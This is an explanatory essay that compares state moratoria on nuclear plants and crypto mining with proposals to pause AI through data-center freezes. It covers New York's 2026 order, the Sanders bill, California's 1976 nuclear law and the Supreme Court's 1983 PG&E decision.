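# What state moratoria on nuclear plants and crypto mining reveal about pausing AI infrastructure

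## What is an infrastructure moratorium, and what would it mean to pause AI with one?

An infrastructure moratorium is a legal freeze on approving or building a class of projects, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. American towns use short ones to pause some kinds of building while they rewrite their rules. States have used bigger ones. California has had a conditional freeze on new nuclear plants since 1976, and in 2022 New York stopped issuing permits for certain cryptocurrency mines for two years. In July 2026 New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on new data centers, according to the congressional briefing *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026). Some members of Congress now propose a national freeze on data centers to slow artificial intelligence itself, a much more ambitious use of a moratorium.

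Lawyers often define a moratorium more narrowly. In *Moratorium Nation*, a working paper on 222 local freezes of data centers, wind and solar farms and battery sites, Bommarito (2026) defines it as a temporary measure that accompanies an active planning process and addresses identified concerns. He argues that a measure missing any of these elements is really a permanent ban, an arbitrary freeze or an indefinite delay. California's nuclear law fits this definition poorly because it has no end date and stays in force until there is a federal solution for nuclear waste. People still call it a moratorium, and this broader sense is more useful here because open-ended freezes come closest to what many advocates of an AI pause have in mind.

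A permanent ban, unlike a moratorium, has no built-in way to end, though one often leads to the other. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Temporary Pause on New Data Center Developments (Moratoriums)* gives the example of Groton, Connecticut, which passed a one-year moratorium on data centers above 5,000 square feet and later banned those above 12,500. A permit condition lets a project go ahead on set terms. A 2025 Texas law requires data centers to take part in programs that cut demand when the grid runs short, and to accept being first in line for disconnection.

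A local zoning pause is a moratorium, but it covers only land within the town or county that adopts it. The local government stops handling applications for one land use, usually so it can revise its code. Examples in Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* run from 60 days in Ypsilanti, Michigan, to almost three years in Harvey County, Kansas. Localities have only the powers their state gives them, and courts in Pennsylvania and Virginia have held that general zoning law does not include the power to impose moratoria.

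### The parts of a moratorium

Two laws that both go by the name can do very different things, and most of the difference lies in a few drafting choices.

Moratoria differ in what they freeze. New York's 2026 order stops the state environmental agency from issuing discretionary permits, so builders that already have their permits can continue. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, would go much further. Construction could not "commence or proceed", which would stop work on half-built sites, and owners could not upgrade existing ones.

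Moratoria can also differ in the size of project they cover. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that set the threshold at 20 megawatts of peak demand, as Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) reports. Forty days later, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order that set it at 50 megawatts. The number matters because any threshold gives developers a reason to build just below it.

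The most common exemption from a moratorium is grandfathering, which leaves existing or already approved facilities outside the new restriction. DeKalb County, Georgia, for example, let data centers that were already operating lawfully continue. Drafters can also exempt facilities by purpose. Hochul's order, for instance, exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education. But of the 348 local texts that Bommarito analyzed in detail, 77% had no exemptions and 59% did not define the use they froze.

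How long a freeze lasts depends mostly on its lifting condition, the event or official finding that ends it, and on who can bring that about. New York's order ends when the state's Department of Public Service completes a generic environmental impact statement (GEIS), a New York study of the effects of a whole class of projects rather than a single site, so the state controls when the freeze ends. Several nuclear moratoria have lifting conditions that the state does not control. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *What is a Nuclear Power Plant Construction Moratorium?* describes four forms: an outright freeze, a requirement that the legislature approve any plant, a requirement that voters do, and a freeze until the federal government has a permanent repository for nuclear waste. A state that chooses the last form depends on the federal government, which may never open a repository.

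The last part is the sunset, a date on which a moratorium ends automatically, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. The New York legislature's bill would have ended its moratorium after a year. Hochul has also described her pause as lasting about a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that the order contains no fixed deadline. Statutes often limit local pauses to a year. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court majority accepted a 32-month building freeze around Lake Tahoe but said that any moratorium longer than a year may well deserve "special skepticism".

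A law with only a sunset can expire before anybody has solved the problem, while a law with only a lifting condition can stay in force after the problem, or everyone who cared about it, is gone.

### What a moratorium is for

In Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?*, Melissa Birchard sorts state and local proposals for data center moratoria by their goals. Moratoria on nuclear plants and crypto mines also differ in their goals, and it helps to separate three aims across all these cases.

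A government may want to prevent a local harm. DeKalb County's board cited diesel fumes, water demand, stormwater, noise and electric rates, all from one proposed campus. If the developer builds two states away instead, the county has still achieved its goal.

Or it may want time for study. The agency at Lake Tahoe froze building while it worked out how much development the lake could bear. The Supreme Court recognized that such an agency needs a freeze because owners who learn that rules are coming have an incentive to build quickly before the rules arrive. A moratorium with this aim succeeds if it produces good rules, after which building resumes.

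The remaining aim is to hold back a technology. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez present their bill this way, and the announcement from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, calls it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". A freeze with this aim succeeds only if the technology advances more slowly everywhere that matters.

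A single vote in a legislature can reflect all three motives, but a law built for one aim may serve another badly. A state worried about household electricity bills, for example, might sensibly freeze data centers that draw on the public grid but exempt those with behind-the-meter power, meaning electricity a site uses straight from a generator next to it. About a quarter of planned data center capacity is meant to run this way, Lawson and colleagues report, though only about 2% of the announced behind-the-meter power was operating by mid-2026. A freeze with this exemption may well protect household bills, but it would do almost nothing to slow AI, because the chips do the same work wherever their power comes from.

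A study pause is similarly flawed as a way to slow AI. The New York study covers the grid, water, air quality and host communities. The pause ends when the department finishes the study, whether or not AI models have become any safer.

The biggest mismatch concerns relocation (economists also call it leakage), in which activity moves elsewhere because one jurisdiction restricts it. Relocation is fine, even welcome, for a county that wants less noise, but it defeats a law meant to hold back a technology. Sanders's bill would address this by also barring exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, a remedy available to Congress but not to New York's legislature.

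The same bill combines several aims in its condition for lifting the moratorium. Congress would have to pass laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, spread AI's gains to workers, keep data centers from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change, deny them subsidies, and secure union jobs. A law that addressed only dangerous models would not meet that condition, though Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time.

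### Who governs land and electricity

States have a general authority, called the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no such general power. States delegate part of their police power to towns and counties, mostly through zoning laws, and can take it back. West Virginia took some back in 2025 by barring local rules that would limit large data center projects.

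The federal government and the states share authority over electricity. Under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the transmission of power between states and wholesale sales, where generators sell to utilities. The states regulate retail sales to homes and businesses, local wires, and which kinds of power plants can be built and where. Some plants also need a federal license, such as nuclear reactors, which are licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most of Texas is outside FERC's jurisdiction because its grid does not exchange power with its neighbors.

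Data centers have put this division under some strain, since one of them can draw as much power as a city. In June 2026 FERC claimed exclusive authority over the terms of interstate transmission service for very large users. According to Van Ness Feldman's summary of the orders, *FERC Acts on Large Load Integration* (2026), FERC also acknowledged that states still control retail sales to such users and the siting and construction of their buildings. So a state can refuse a data center a permit, but it can't change the federal rules for transmitting power to one. Under the doctrine of preemption, valid federal law displaces state law that is in the same field or conflicts with it.

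A state moratorium affects AI indirectly, through the state's powers over land, air, water and retail electricity.

### Mines, data centers and megawatts

Proof-of-work mining is a way of earning cryptocurrency by running computers that race to solve puzzles. In Bitcoin, for example, a miner bundles recent payments, adds a trial number and runs them through a formula whose output can't be predicted without doing the calculation. If the output falls below a target, the miner wins new coins, and everyone else can check the win almost instantly. Otherwise, the machine tries another number, repeating this trillions of times a second. The network keeps adjusting the target so that a win comes about every ten minutes however many machines are running. Adding machines therefore earns their owner a larger share of the same coins, but it also raises total electricity use. Defenders say the extra work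 makes the payment record harder to falsify.

A data center is a building that houses servers, storage and network equipment. A crypto mine is a specialized kind of data center. Ordinary data centers host websites, store company records and, increasingly, run AI models.

Data centers are measured in megawatts because utilities struggle to find enough electricity for them, and because floor space is a poor guide to what is inside. A megawatt is a million watts, and it measures the rate at which a site can draw power, not the amount it uses over a year. Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* estimates that about 100 megawatts will supply 80,000 American households. The largest AI site in operation, in New Carlisle, runs about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, while the whole city of San Diego draws about 800 on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest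 AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Cooling and other overhead also take power, and Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts an AI site's total draw at 20 to 50% above that of its computers. A site with 40 megawatts of computers would draw 48 to 60 megawatts in all, so whether it crosses New York's threshold could depend on whether officials count the overhead.

A limit on megawatts is only an indirect limit on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. A training run's compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is the number of chips times the operations each performs per second times the seconds they run. Power limits how many chips can run at once, but not for how long. A 49-megawatt site that trains for six months can do as much as a 98-megawatt site with the same type of chips does in three. Chips also keep improving, so a fixed number of megawatts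 can support more compute each year.

### Three things people call an AI pause

A freeze on new data centers limits the growth of compute, but existing sites can still train and run models. Its effects therefore build up slowly, over the years when new capacity would have opened. Sanders's ban on upgrades would limit compute sooner, because owners could not refit existing sites with new chips.

A cap on the compute used in one training run sets a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule applies. It could bind the largest developers the day it took effect, in the data centers they already have. It would not stop them from building more data centers, or from serving a billion users with models they had already trained. The best-known call for a pause, the March 2023 open letter quoted in the U.S. Senate bill, called for laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful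 than GPT-4" for at least six months. A limit based on an existing model is easy to understand but hard to enforce, because nobody knows for sure how powerful a model will be until it is trained. A developer can estimate a training run's compute beforehand, which makes a limit based on the number of operations easier to enforce.

A halt to releasing models keeps them from the public but allows companies to train them and use them in-house. That may be enough if the worry is fraud or bad medical advice, but it does little about a model that is dangerous to its own developer. Sanders's bill in effect uses a freeze on construction to get federal control over releases.

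A compute-based pause is a halt or cap on AI development enforced by limiting chips, data centers or the size of training runs. The term covers the freeze and the cap, but not a release rule alone.

### Why nuclear plants and mines

Few technologies have gone through anything like a compute-based pause, so the comparisons have to come from similar cases. Nuclear plants and proof-of-work mines are large, closely tied to the power supply, and hard to hide, and states have paused both. Fourteen states adopted some restriction on new reactors, starting with Rhode Island in 1974, and New York's mining law covers buildings physically much like data centers.

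The nuclear and crypto moratoria are also useful to compare because the laws are written differently and the industries sell different products. California's nuclear law has no end date and applies until a set condition is met, while New York's mining law had a two-year limit. A reactor can sell power only to customers its wires reach, whereas a crypto mine's coins are worth the same wherever the machines are. AI is more like crypto mining in this respect.

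Neither nuclear plants nor crypto mines are a close match for AI. The most important difference is that a trained model is a file. Shutting down a reactor or a mine stops its output, but once a developer has a trained model, copies can run in any data center with suitable chips, including those grandfathered under a moratorium.

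## How does California's 1976 nuclear law work, and why has it never been lifted?

California's nuclear moratorium began as the moderate option. In the early 1970s the state's energy use was growing by 7 to 8% a year and many people looked to reactors to keep up, but a utility needed more than 30 permits before it could start building one. The Legislature responded in 1974 with the Warren-Alquist Act, which set up the Energy Commission to forecast demand and certify power plant sites. Meanwhile, opponents of nuclear power, who had lost a 1972 ballot measure for a five-year halt to construction, got a tougher one, Proposition 15, onto the June 1976 ballot.

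Proposition 15 threatened existing plants as well as new ones. According to Mata (1978), in *Denial of Land Use to New Nuclear Powerplants in California*, it would have phased out nuclear power in the state unless accident victims were assured full compensation. Two-thirds of the Legislature would also have had to find that reactor safety systems worked and that radioactive waste could be stored safely for centuries. A minority of legislators could therefore have ended nuclear power in California by withholding their votes.

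An Assembly committee under Charles Warren held long hearings and approved four bills as milder alternatives to Proposition 15. Governor Jerry Brown signed three of them on June 3, 1976, shortly before the vote on the proposition. The fourth, on liability for accidents, failed. Most utilities backed the new laws because they hoped to ward off Proposition 15, according to *San Diego Gas and Electric, Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant Collection*, an archive guide from San Diego State University. Voters then rejected the proposition, leaving the utilities with the compromise. Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) later fought it up to the U.S. Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1983.

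### What the three sections require

The bills became sections 25524.1, 25524.2 and 25524.3 of California's Public Resources Code. Each barred the Energy Commission from approving a new nuclear plant until a condition was met.

Section 25524.3 was a pause for study. The Commission had to investigate whether building reactors underground or covering them with earth was necessary, effective and affordable. It also had to hold hearings and send its recommendations to the Legislature, which then had a year to consider them. The state controlled every step, so this freeze could end. The Legislature's 2026 digest of the nuclear restrictions, which GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026) reproduces, lists only the conditions in the other two sections.

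Section 25524.1 concerns reprocessing, which separates used reactor fuel into waste and material for new fuel. Under the text on FindLaw, a reactor that requires reprocessing cannot be certified until the Commission finds that the federal government has approved a technology for reprocessing plants and that the technology exists. This condition matters less now than it did in 1976, because the federal government soon afterward put off commercial reprocessing indefinitely and American reactors have run without it. Before certifying any plant, the Commission must also find that there will be enough capacity to reprocess or store its used fuel when needed, with enough space always free on site to unload the whole reactor core.

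Section 25524.2 is the part of the law that has kept new reactors out. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 25524.2*, the Commission must find that the United States has approved a way to dispose of high-level nuclear waste, and that this "demonstrated technology or means" already exists. High-level waste is the most radioactive kind, and at a power plant it is mostly used fuel. The section defines disposal as "permanent and terminal disposition", so storing the fuel in steel and concrete casks next to the reactor doesn't count, however safe the casks are.

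The condition requires the technology to exist, but nobody has to have built a repository by the time the Commission makes its finding. A method that would let later generations retrieve the waste can also qualify.

Under the law, the Commission must still accept and process applications for nuclear plants, and other agencies can issue their own permits, but nobody may start installing permanent equipment or structures. The current text exempts four reactors by name, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre, that utilities were already building in 1976. The law applies only to fission, so it would not cover a fusion plant.

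### What it would take to lift the freeze today

If a utility applied to build a reactor in California today, the Energy Commission would have to process the application, but the utility could spend years and a lot of money on it without any right to build.

The federal government would have to act first. The statute does not say which federal agency is the "authorized" one or what form its approval should take. The obvious form is a Nuclear Regulatory Commission license for a repository, though the wording could allow something less. The commission has never found that a demonstrated disposal technology exists, according to *AB 2647* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Natural Resources. For a repository license, the Department of Energy would have to apply and Congress would have to provide the money, so either could stop the process.

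Even if federal regulators approved a disposal method, California's Energy Commission would still have to find for itself that the technology existed and had been demonstrated. The governor appoints the commissioners, so a governor who opposed nuclear power could appoint people unlikely to make that finding. The law also sets no deadline for their decision.

The Commission would send a favorable finding to the Legislature, with its reasons, at least six months before the end of the two-year session. For the session that ends in November 2028, the deadline would be the end of May 2028. Legislative leaders would assign the report to policy committees, which would start a period of 100 legislative days. Only days when the houses meet count, so the wait would be much longer than 100 calendar days. If neither house acted in that time, the Commission could start certifying reactors.

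Either house could interrupt this by passing a resolution that disaffirms the finding. The resolution needs a majority of the house's members, which is 41 votes in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate, and the governor cannot veto a resolution. But the house has to give its reasons and, as far as it can, tell the Commission how to bring the finding into line with the law. The Commission would then re-examine the question. If the Commission withdrew the finding, the freeze would stay.

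If the Commission renewed its finding, another 100 legislative days would begin. This time, both houses would have to pass a statute to void the finding, and the governor could veto it. So 21 senators could delay the end of the moratorium, perhaps by a year or more, but to prevent it they would need the Assembly and usually the governor. Once the moratorium ended, our utility would still need the storage finding for its own plant, the Commission's ordinary certificate and a federal license to build.

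The procedure is more favorable to reactors than its reputation suggests, because the finding stands if legislators do nothing. A bill to repeal the moratorium needs legislators to pass it, and a single committee can block it. The main difficulty is obtaining the finding.

### The argument over "demonstrated"

In 1977 the Commission held hearings on whether it could make the findings. Utilities and reactor companies argued that it could. One of their witnesses, John Rae, a retired historian of technology at Harvey Mudd College, used the steam engine, the moving assembly line and the modern airliner in *"Demonstrated" Technology* to argue that engineers demonstrate a technology well before anybody runs it at full scale. James Watt's first engine of 1769 never went into commercial use, but it proved that his separate condenser worked. Ford tried the assembly line on one component, the magneto,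 before he built whole cars that way. Rae concluded that, by the same standard, engineers had already demonstrated nuclear waste disposal. He could cite an American Physical Society report, which held that the necessary technologies existed or needed only straightforward extensions of existing ones.

Rae was right that a demonstration does not require a finished industry, and the statute does not require one either. But his examples are a poor fit for waste. A test flight shows within hours whether an airplane flies, while a repository has to contain its waste for thousands of years, and no pilot project can run that long. Calling the technology "demonstrated" therefore means relying on geology and modeling in place of a full test. Whether that is good enough is a judgment, and the federal government's own auditors had doubts. A late-1970s report by the GAO, which audits federal programs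 for Congress, found a lack of demonstrated technologies for safely disposing of high-level waste.

On January 25, 1978, the Commission decided that it could not make the findings. Three utilities asked it to reconsider, and in March it refused, saying there was no final decision to reconsider. In its order (copy in Ryan, 1978, *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*), the Commission called the January decision advisory. A separate provision had required it to tell the Legislature by mid-January whether it could make the findings yet, mainly so that legislators could decide whether to exempt a plant that a utility had already proposed. The main sections of the law set no deadline, and the Commission promised to keep watching for new evidence.

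In the order, the Commission also listed federal steps that might change its mind, including environmental standards for waste disposal, criteria for designing a repository, and the opening of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground site in New Mexico. It expected most of these by about 1980 and the rest within a few years after. Its members do not seem to have considered the ban permanent.

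### Sundesert, the one plant that tested the law

The proposed plant was Sundesert. San Diego Gas & Electric began planning it in 1972, bought land in the desert near Blythe in 1975, and filed its notice of intent in February 1976, about three and a half months before Brown signed the new laws. The utility planned two 950-megawatt reactors, the first to open in 1985. Los Angeles, several smaller cities and the state's own water department had shares in the project. The laws exempted plants already under construction, but Sundesert had not reached that stage.

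Sundesert's supporters asked the Legislature for an exemption. In December 1977 the Commission gave the project preliminary approval, but halved its size and attached many restrictions. A month later it advised legislators against the exemption because no nuclear plant had a permanent place to send its waste. It had found no flaw specific to Sundesert.

The Senate voted 21 to 10 for the exemption anyway. *Statement in Support of the Sundesert Nuclear Power Plant* (1978), a draft letter supporting the bill, argued that letting the plant go ahead would follow the wishes of voters, who had rejected Proposition 15, and that abandoning a project begun before the new law passed would be unjust to San Diego's ratepayers. It also cited the physicists' report as proof that the waste condition had been met in substance. But a key Assembly committee rejected the exemption nine to four, and the project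 died.

Sundesert faced financial objections as well as concerns about waste. Hutchison's May 1978 newspaper report, *California may drop nuclear-power plans*, put the cost at $2.3 billion, which critics thought was more than the companies could afford. Critics also disliked the plan to raise customers' rates in advance to pay for construction. Even if the exemption had passed, the companies would still have had to raise the money. The moratorium gave undecided legislators a reason to say no without judging the economics.

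No other developer has tested the law. Later decisions were about the plants California already had, all of which have closed except Diablo Canyon. Sacramento voters shut Rancho Seco in 1989, and San Onofre's owners retired its last two reactors in 2013. A 2022 law lets Diablo Canyon's two reactors run until 2029 and 2030, and Governor Gavin Newsom said in August 2026 that he would not extend them further (Baustin, 2026, *Gavin Newsom says he won’t extend operations*). His term ends in January 2027, so his successors may decide otherwise. If they do not, the last grandfathered plant will close while the freeze on new ones is still in force.

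### Yucca Mountain

The condition for lifting the moratorium depends on a federal program that has failed for reasons outside California's control. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the federal government became responsible for disposing of used fuel and was to start collecting it from power plants by 1998. Congress later chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the single site for a deep repository.

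By 2006 the Department of Energy hoped to apply for a license for Yucca Mountain in 2008 and start shipments in early 2017, 19 years late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal* (2006). The department did apply, but after Barack Obama, who had promised to close the project, became president, it asked to withdraw the application "with prejudice", which would have kept it from applying again for the same site. Power Magazine called Yucca Mountain by far the most expensive in a series of failed repository projects and concluded that politics always beats technology in choosing a site.

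Used fuel has stayed at the reactors that produced it, including the closed ones. Californians have paid billions of dollars toward a repository through their electricity bills. The New Mexico site the Commission was watching in 1978 has taken waste from defense work since 1999, but it does not accept used fuel from power plants.

The Commission has occasionally revisited the question. It said no a second time in 2005, according to *Nuke power*, a Sacramento Bee column (Wiegand, 2007). That year its consultants wrote in a draft report that it "could not approve a license application" for a new nuclear plant at that time, a passage that Mariotte, who ran an anti-nuclear group, quoted approvingly. Another status report followed in 2007. The 2026 Natural Resources analysis found no recent independent evaluation by the Commission and relied on federal reports to establish that there is still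 no repository. The answer is now no mostly by default, because with no repository in prospect, nobody has much reason to start a proceeding.

### The bills that failed, and the one that passed

Because the condition for lifting the moratorium has not been met, people who want new reactors have tried to change the law. Chuck DeVore, a Republican assemblyman, wrote four bills between 2007 and 2009. Two would have repealed the moratorium, and one of those would have replaced it with rules on earthquakes, cooling water and waste storage. The other two would have exempted the first plant that federal regulators granted an early site permit. All four failed in the Assembly's Natural Resources Committee.

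Later bills were narrower. One in 2023 would have exempted small modular reactors, which produce up to 300 megawatts each. It failed in the same committee, and an identical bill died there in 2025 without a hearing. In April 2026 the committee voted down AB 1757, which would have exempted "microreactors" of 20 megawatts or less. A proposed ballot initiative would have voided the 1976 law, but it never took effect. Committee to Bridge the Gap, an opponent, describes it in *Official Summary of Proposed Nuclear Initiative Estimates Costs in Billions of Dollars*.

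AB 2647, by Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, a Democrat, began in February 2026 as the broadest of the recent attempts. It would have exempted reactor designs that federal regulators licensed after January 1, 2005, which would in effect have ended the moratorium, according to Nuclear News (2026). Bloomberg Government's *California Reconsiders Nuclear Amid AI Power Supply Crunch* (2026) linked the new interest in nuclear power to electricity demand from AI and the state's climate goals. After the microreactor bill failed, Calderon replaced the exemption with a study, and the committee passed the bill 11 to 1.

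In April some opponents announced that the bill had been defeated, but only its exemption had been. Senate committee staff warned in June that the bill gave the Energy Commission too little time. Legislators moved the deadline from July 2027 to January 1, 2028, and added a review of the cost of keeping nuclear fuel secure. The Assembly approved the final version 71 to 1, and Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026.

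The moratorium is still in force. The new law requires the Commission to assess whether nuclear plants could help meet California's electricity needs at a reasonable cost, and to recommend changes to sections 25524.1 and 25524.2. It also lets state agencies evaluate nuclear power in their planning despite the freeze. When the agencies modeled routes to carbon-free electricity in 2021, they left out new reactors because the law barred them, according to Calderon's statement in the Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *AB 2647* (2026). As an unintended result, the state had also stopped working out what the freeze cost.

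### A sensible condition, or one the state cannot meet?

Defenders of the law think it is working. Christie, in *Happy Birthday, Nuclear Safeguards Act*, an article for the Sierra Club, writes that the federal government promised an answer to the waste problem and let the industry build before it had one. The 1976 law rightly required the answer first. Fifty years of missed deadlines support his argument. If California had trusted the federal promise, it would probably have more used fuel stored beside reactors today and still nowhere to send it.

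Critics see the law as a disguised ban. Lambermont (2026), in *Ensuring Power Reliability in California*, a briefing for the Independent Institute, argues that it used waste "as a cudgel" against all new reactors, although plants across the country store their used fuel safely. She concedes that nobody can know whether a utility would have built a reactor in California without the law. The Breakthrough Institute's *Modernizing California's Nuclear Policy*, written in support of AB 2647, calls the restriction outdated. California cannot solve the waste problem itself because permanent disposal is a federal responsibility. Despite the restriction, the state's code still includes a policy of encouraging nuclear energy wherever feasible.

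I think the claim that the law was a disguised ban is the weaker half of the critics' case. The utilities backed the law, and the Commission's 1978 order reads as though its members expected the federal government to proceed with its waste program. It is harder to answer the critics' other argument, that once the federal program stalled, the condition no longer reflected anything about reactors or their waste. Even making cask storage ten times safer would not have brought the Commission any closer to the finding needed to lift the moratorium.

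The two sides mostly disagree about whether it is acceptable to store used fuel above ground for as long as it takes. If it is, the law has applied the wrong test for decades. Otherwise, the freeze should stay until there is a repository, or at least an approved plan for one. No finding under section 25524.2 can settle this, because the definition of disposal already determines the answer. The Commission will have to take a position on that definition in its recommendations to the Legislature, due by January 2028.

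## Why did the Supreme Court let California's moratorium stand?

Most of California's utilities had backed the 1976 laws to head off something worse, but in 1978, the year the Sundesert project ended, PG&E and Southern California Edison asked a federal district court to void many of the state's rules on power plants. They mainly challenged section 25524.2, the waste provision that froze new reactors, and section 25524.1(b), which requires each plant to have enough room to store its used fuel. They argued that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, under which the federal government licenses reactors, preempted both.

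The utilities won in district court in 1980. The court struck down both provisions, concluding that the provisions and the Energy Commission's failure to make the required findings had made investing in nuclear plants "an unreasonable risk". Another federal court had ruled against the waste provision in 1979, in a suit by an engineer who lost his job when the owners of a proposed plant abandoned it.

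The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed both rulings in 1981. It decided that the engineer had no right to sue, that the challenge to the storage rule was premature, and that the waste provision was valid. The utilities took their case to the Supreme Court with the federal government's support, and about thirty other states filed briefs for California. All nine justices sided with the state in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Justice Byron White wrote for seven of them. Harry Blackmun, joined by John Paul Stevens, agreed with the result but objected to an important part of the reasoning.

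### Suing before anyone had applied to build

Neither company had an application pending, so the justices had to decide whether the dispute was "ripe", meaning ready for a court to settle. That depends on whether judges can decide the issue now and how much waiting would hurt the parties.

White thought the challenge to the waste provision was clearly ready for the Court to decide, because preemption is mostly a question of law and the judges didn't need to know how the Energy Commission would interpret "demonstrated technology". Waiting would also have been expensive. A new reactor took 12 to 14 years to plan, and PG&E had spent at least $10 million before filing its first notice with the state. Without a ruling, a utility would have had to spend millions more and hope that, by the time it needed a certificate, the Commission had made its finding or a court had struck down the law.

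The storage rule was different because the Commission applied it to one plant at a time. Nobody could know whether the Commission would ever find a particular plant's storage inadequate, so the Court did not decide whether the rule was valid. A blanket freeze is therefore easier to challenge early than a case-by-case rule, which may be safe from challenge until somebody has spent money on an application.

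### Radiation safety and everything else

Congress had not expressly barred states from refusing new reactors, so the utilities had to rely on field and conflict preemption. They argued that federal law fully occupied the field California had entered, and that California's law clashed with federal decisions about nuclear waste and obstructed Congress's aim of promoting nuclear power.

White began with how Congress had divided authority over nuclear power. Nuclear technology was a federal monopoly until 1954, when the Atomic Energy Act let private companies own reactors under federal license. The federal regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was responsible for safety and national security. It did not decide whether a region needed a plant or whether the plant was a good investment, and in 1982 it had repealed its rules on whether a utility could afford to build and run one.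 States had been making those decisions for decades, and White found it "almost inconceivable" that Congress had meant to leave nobody in charge of them.

Two provisions of the Atomic Energy Act supported Justice White's opinion. Section 271 preserved existing state authority over the generation and sale of nuclear power. Section 274(k), which Congress added in 1959, preserved state power to regulate "for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". White concluded that the federal government controls radiation safety, while states decide whether they need more power, what kind of plant should supply it, where to build it and what customers pay.

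California's lawyers argued more broadly that a state could ban new plants until the federal government had satisfied the state's safety concerns, as long as the state didn't regulate how anyone built or ran them. White rejected this. He wrote that a moratorium "grounded in safety concerns" would intrude on an area reserved for the federal government and contradict the NRC's judgment that construction could safely continue. So the Court could uphold the moratorium only if California had a reason for it other than safety.

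### Did California really mean the money?

The state's best evidence was a 1976 report by the Assembly committee that had proposed the bills. The committee called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". Utilities had built small storage pools because they expected to send used fuel away for reprocessing. When that didn't happen, the pools began to fill. A reactor with nowhere to put its used fuel would have to shut down, or its owner would have to spend unpredictable sums to keep it running. Customers might therefore pay for a plant that wasn't producing power.

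The Ninth Circuit had found support for this account in the law's wording. Proposition 15 would have required California to judge whether a disposal method was safe, but section 25524.2 left that judgment to the federal government and required only that an approved method exist.

The utilities thought the economic purpose was a pretext. The law did not address cost, so even an extremely expensive disposal method would lift the freeze. White replied that nobody could estimate the cost until the federal government had chosen a method. The utilities also said that the state already had a Public Utilities Commission to turn down uneconomical plants one by one. White saw nothing wrong with a legislature settling the question for every plant at once, since it did not vary from plant to plant.

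The utilities' evidence that was most awkward for California came from related measures. Proposition 15 had mentioned harm to the state's land and people, and the section that ordered the study of underground reactors mentioned "enhancing the public health and safety". White answered briefly that those measures were not before the Court and that voters had rejected the proposition anyway.

His answers are not equally convincing, because the economic argument explains the storage rule better than the waste provision. Permanent disposal is an indirect way to deal with full storage pools, since more storage would also keep the reactors running. Utilities had been adding storage, which a House committee credited as the main reason that no reactor had yet shut down for lack of it. Still, nobody in 1976 knew what disposal would eventually cost, and that was a real financial risk for a state's electricity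 customers.

White admitted that the evidence of the legislators' motives was open to "varying interpretation" and gave two reasons not to investigate further. Legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons, which makes a single motive hard to find. States also already had enough power over electricity to block every new reactor on economic grounds by denying certificates one at a time, so there was little point in asking whether California had a hidden motive. If states abused this power, Congress could take it away. The Court therefore accepted the state's "avowed economic purpose".

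The opinion is odd because White said a safety motive would invalidate the moratorium, which makes motive decisive, but then declined to investigate it closely. Emily Hammond, in SCOTUSblog's *Virginia's moratorium on uranium mining is not pre-empted*, notes that the Court disavowed a focus on legislative purpose but examined it anyway. Later courts had to decide whether to investigate motive themselves.

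### No conflict with federal policy

The utilities also argued that the moratorium conflicted with earlier federal decisions. In 1977 an environmental group had asked the NRC to stop licensing reactors until their waste could be disposed of permanently. The NRC refused, citing progress toward a repository and the storage available in the meantime. White saw no conflict with California's freeze. The NRC had decided that it was safe to go ahead, but not that reactors were a good investment. Because it had not ordered anybody to build one, a utility could comply with both governments by not building.

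The Nuclear Waste Policy Act was a more serious threat to California's position. Congress had passed it in the closing week of its 1982 session, less than a month before the Supreme Court heard the case. Senator James McClure had added an amendment to the Senate version declaring that the Act itself satisfied any legal requirement for an approved disposal technology. That could have met California's condition before any disposal site was built. The Senate adopted the amendment without debate. At House hearings, witnesses urged members to leave it out so that it would not affect this case. The House committee did so, and Representative Richard Ottinger, who managed the bill, said the aim was "to insure that there be no preemption". White refused to read into the law a provision that Congress had considered and dropped.

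The utilities' last argument was that a freeze on reactors frustrated the purpose of the Atomic Energy Act, which was to get nuclear power built. White accepted more of this argument than the Ninth Circuit had. The lower court had suggested that Congress had become less supportive of nuclear power since 1974, but White was unconvinced, partly because Congress had recently extended the law that limits what the industry owes after an accident. He agreed, however, that Congress did not want nuclear power "at all costs". It had imposed elaborate safety rules and left states free to decide on economic grounds whether to build a reactor or a fossil-fuel plant, so a state that used this freedom to choose something other than a reactor was not defying federal law. White conceded that the utilities' argument had "considerable force" but told them, in effect, to take it to Congress.

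### Blackmun's objection

Blackmun would have gone further than the Court and let a state refuse nuclear plants for any reason, even "fear of a core meltdown". In his view, the federal government controls how to build and operate a reactor safely, and the states decide whether to have one.

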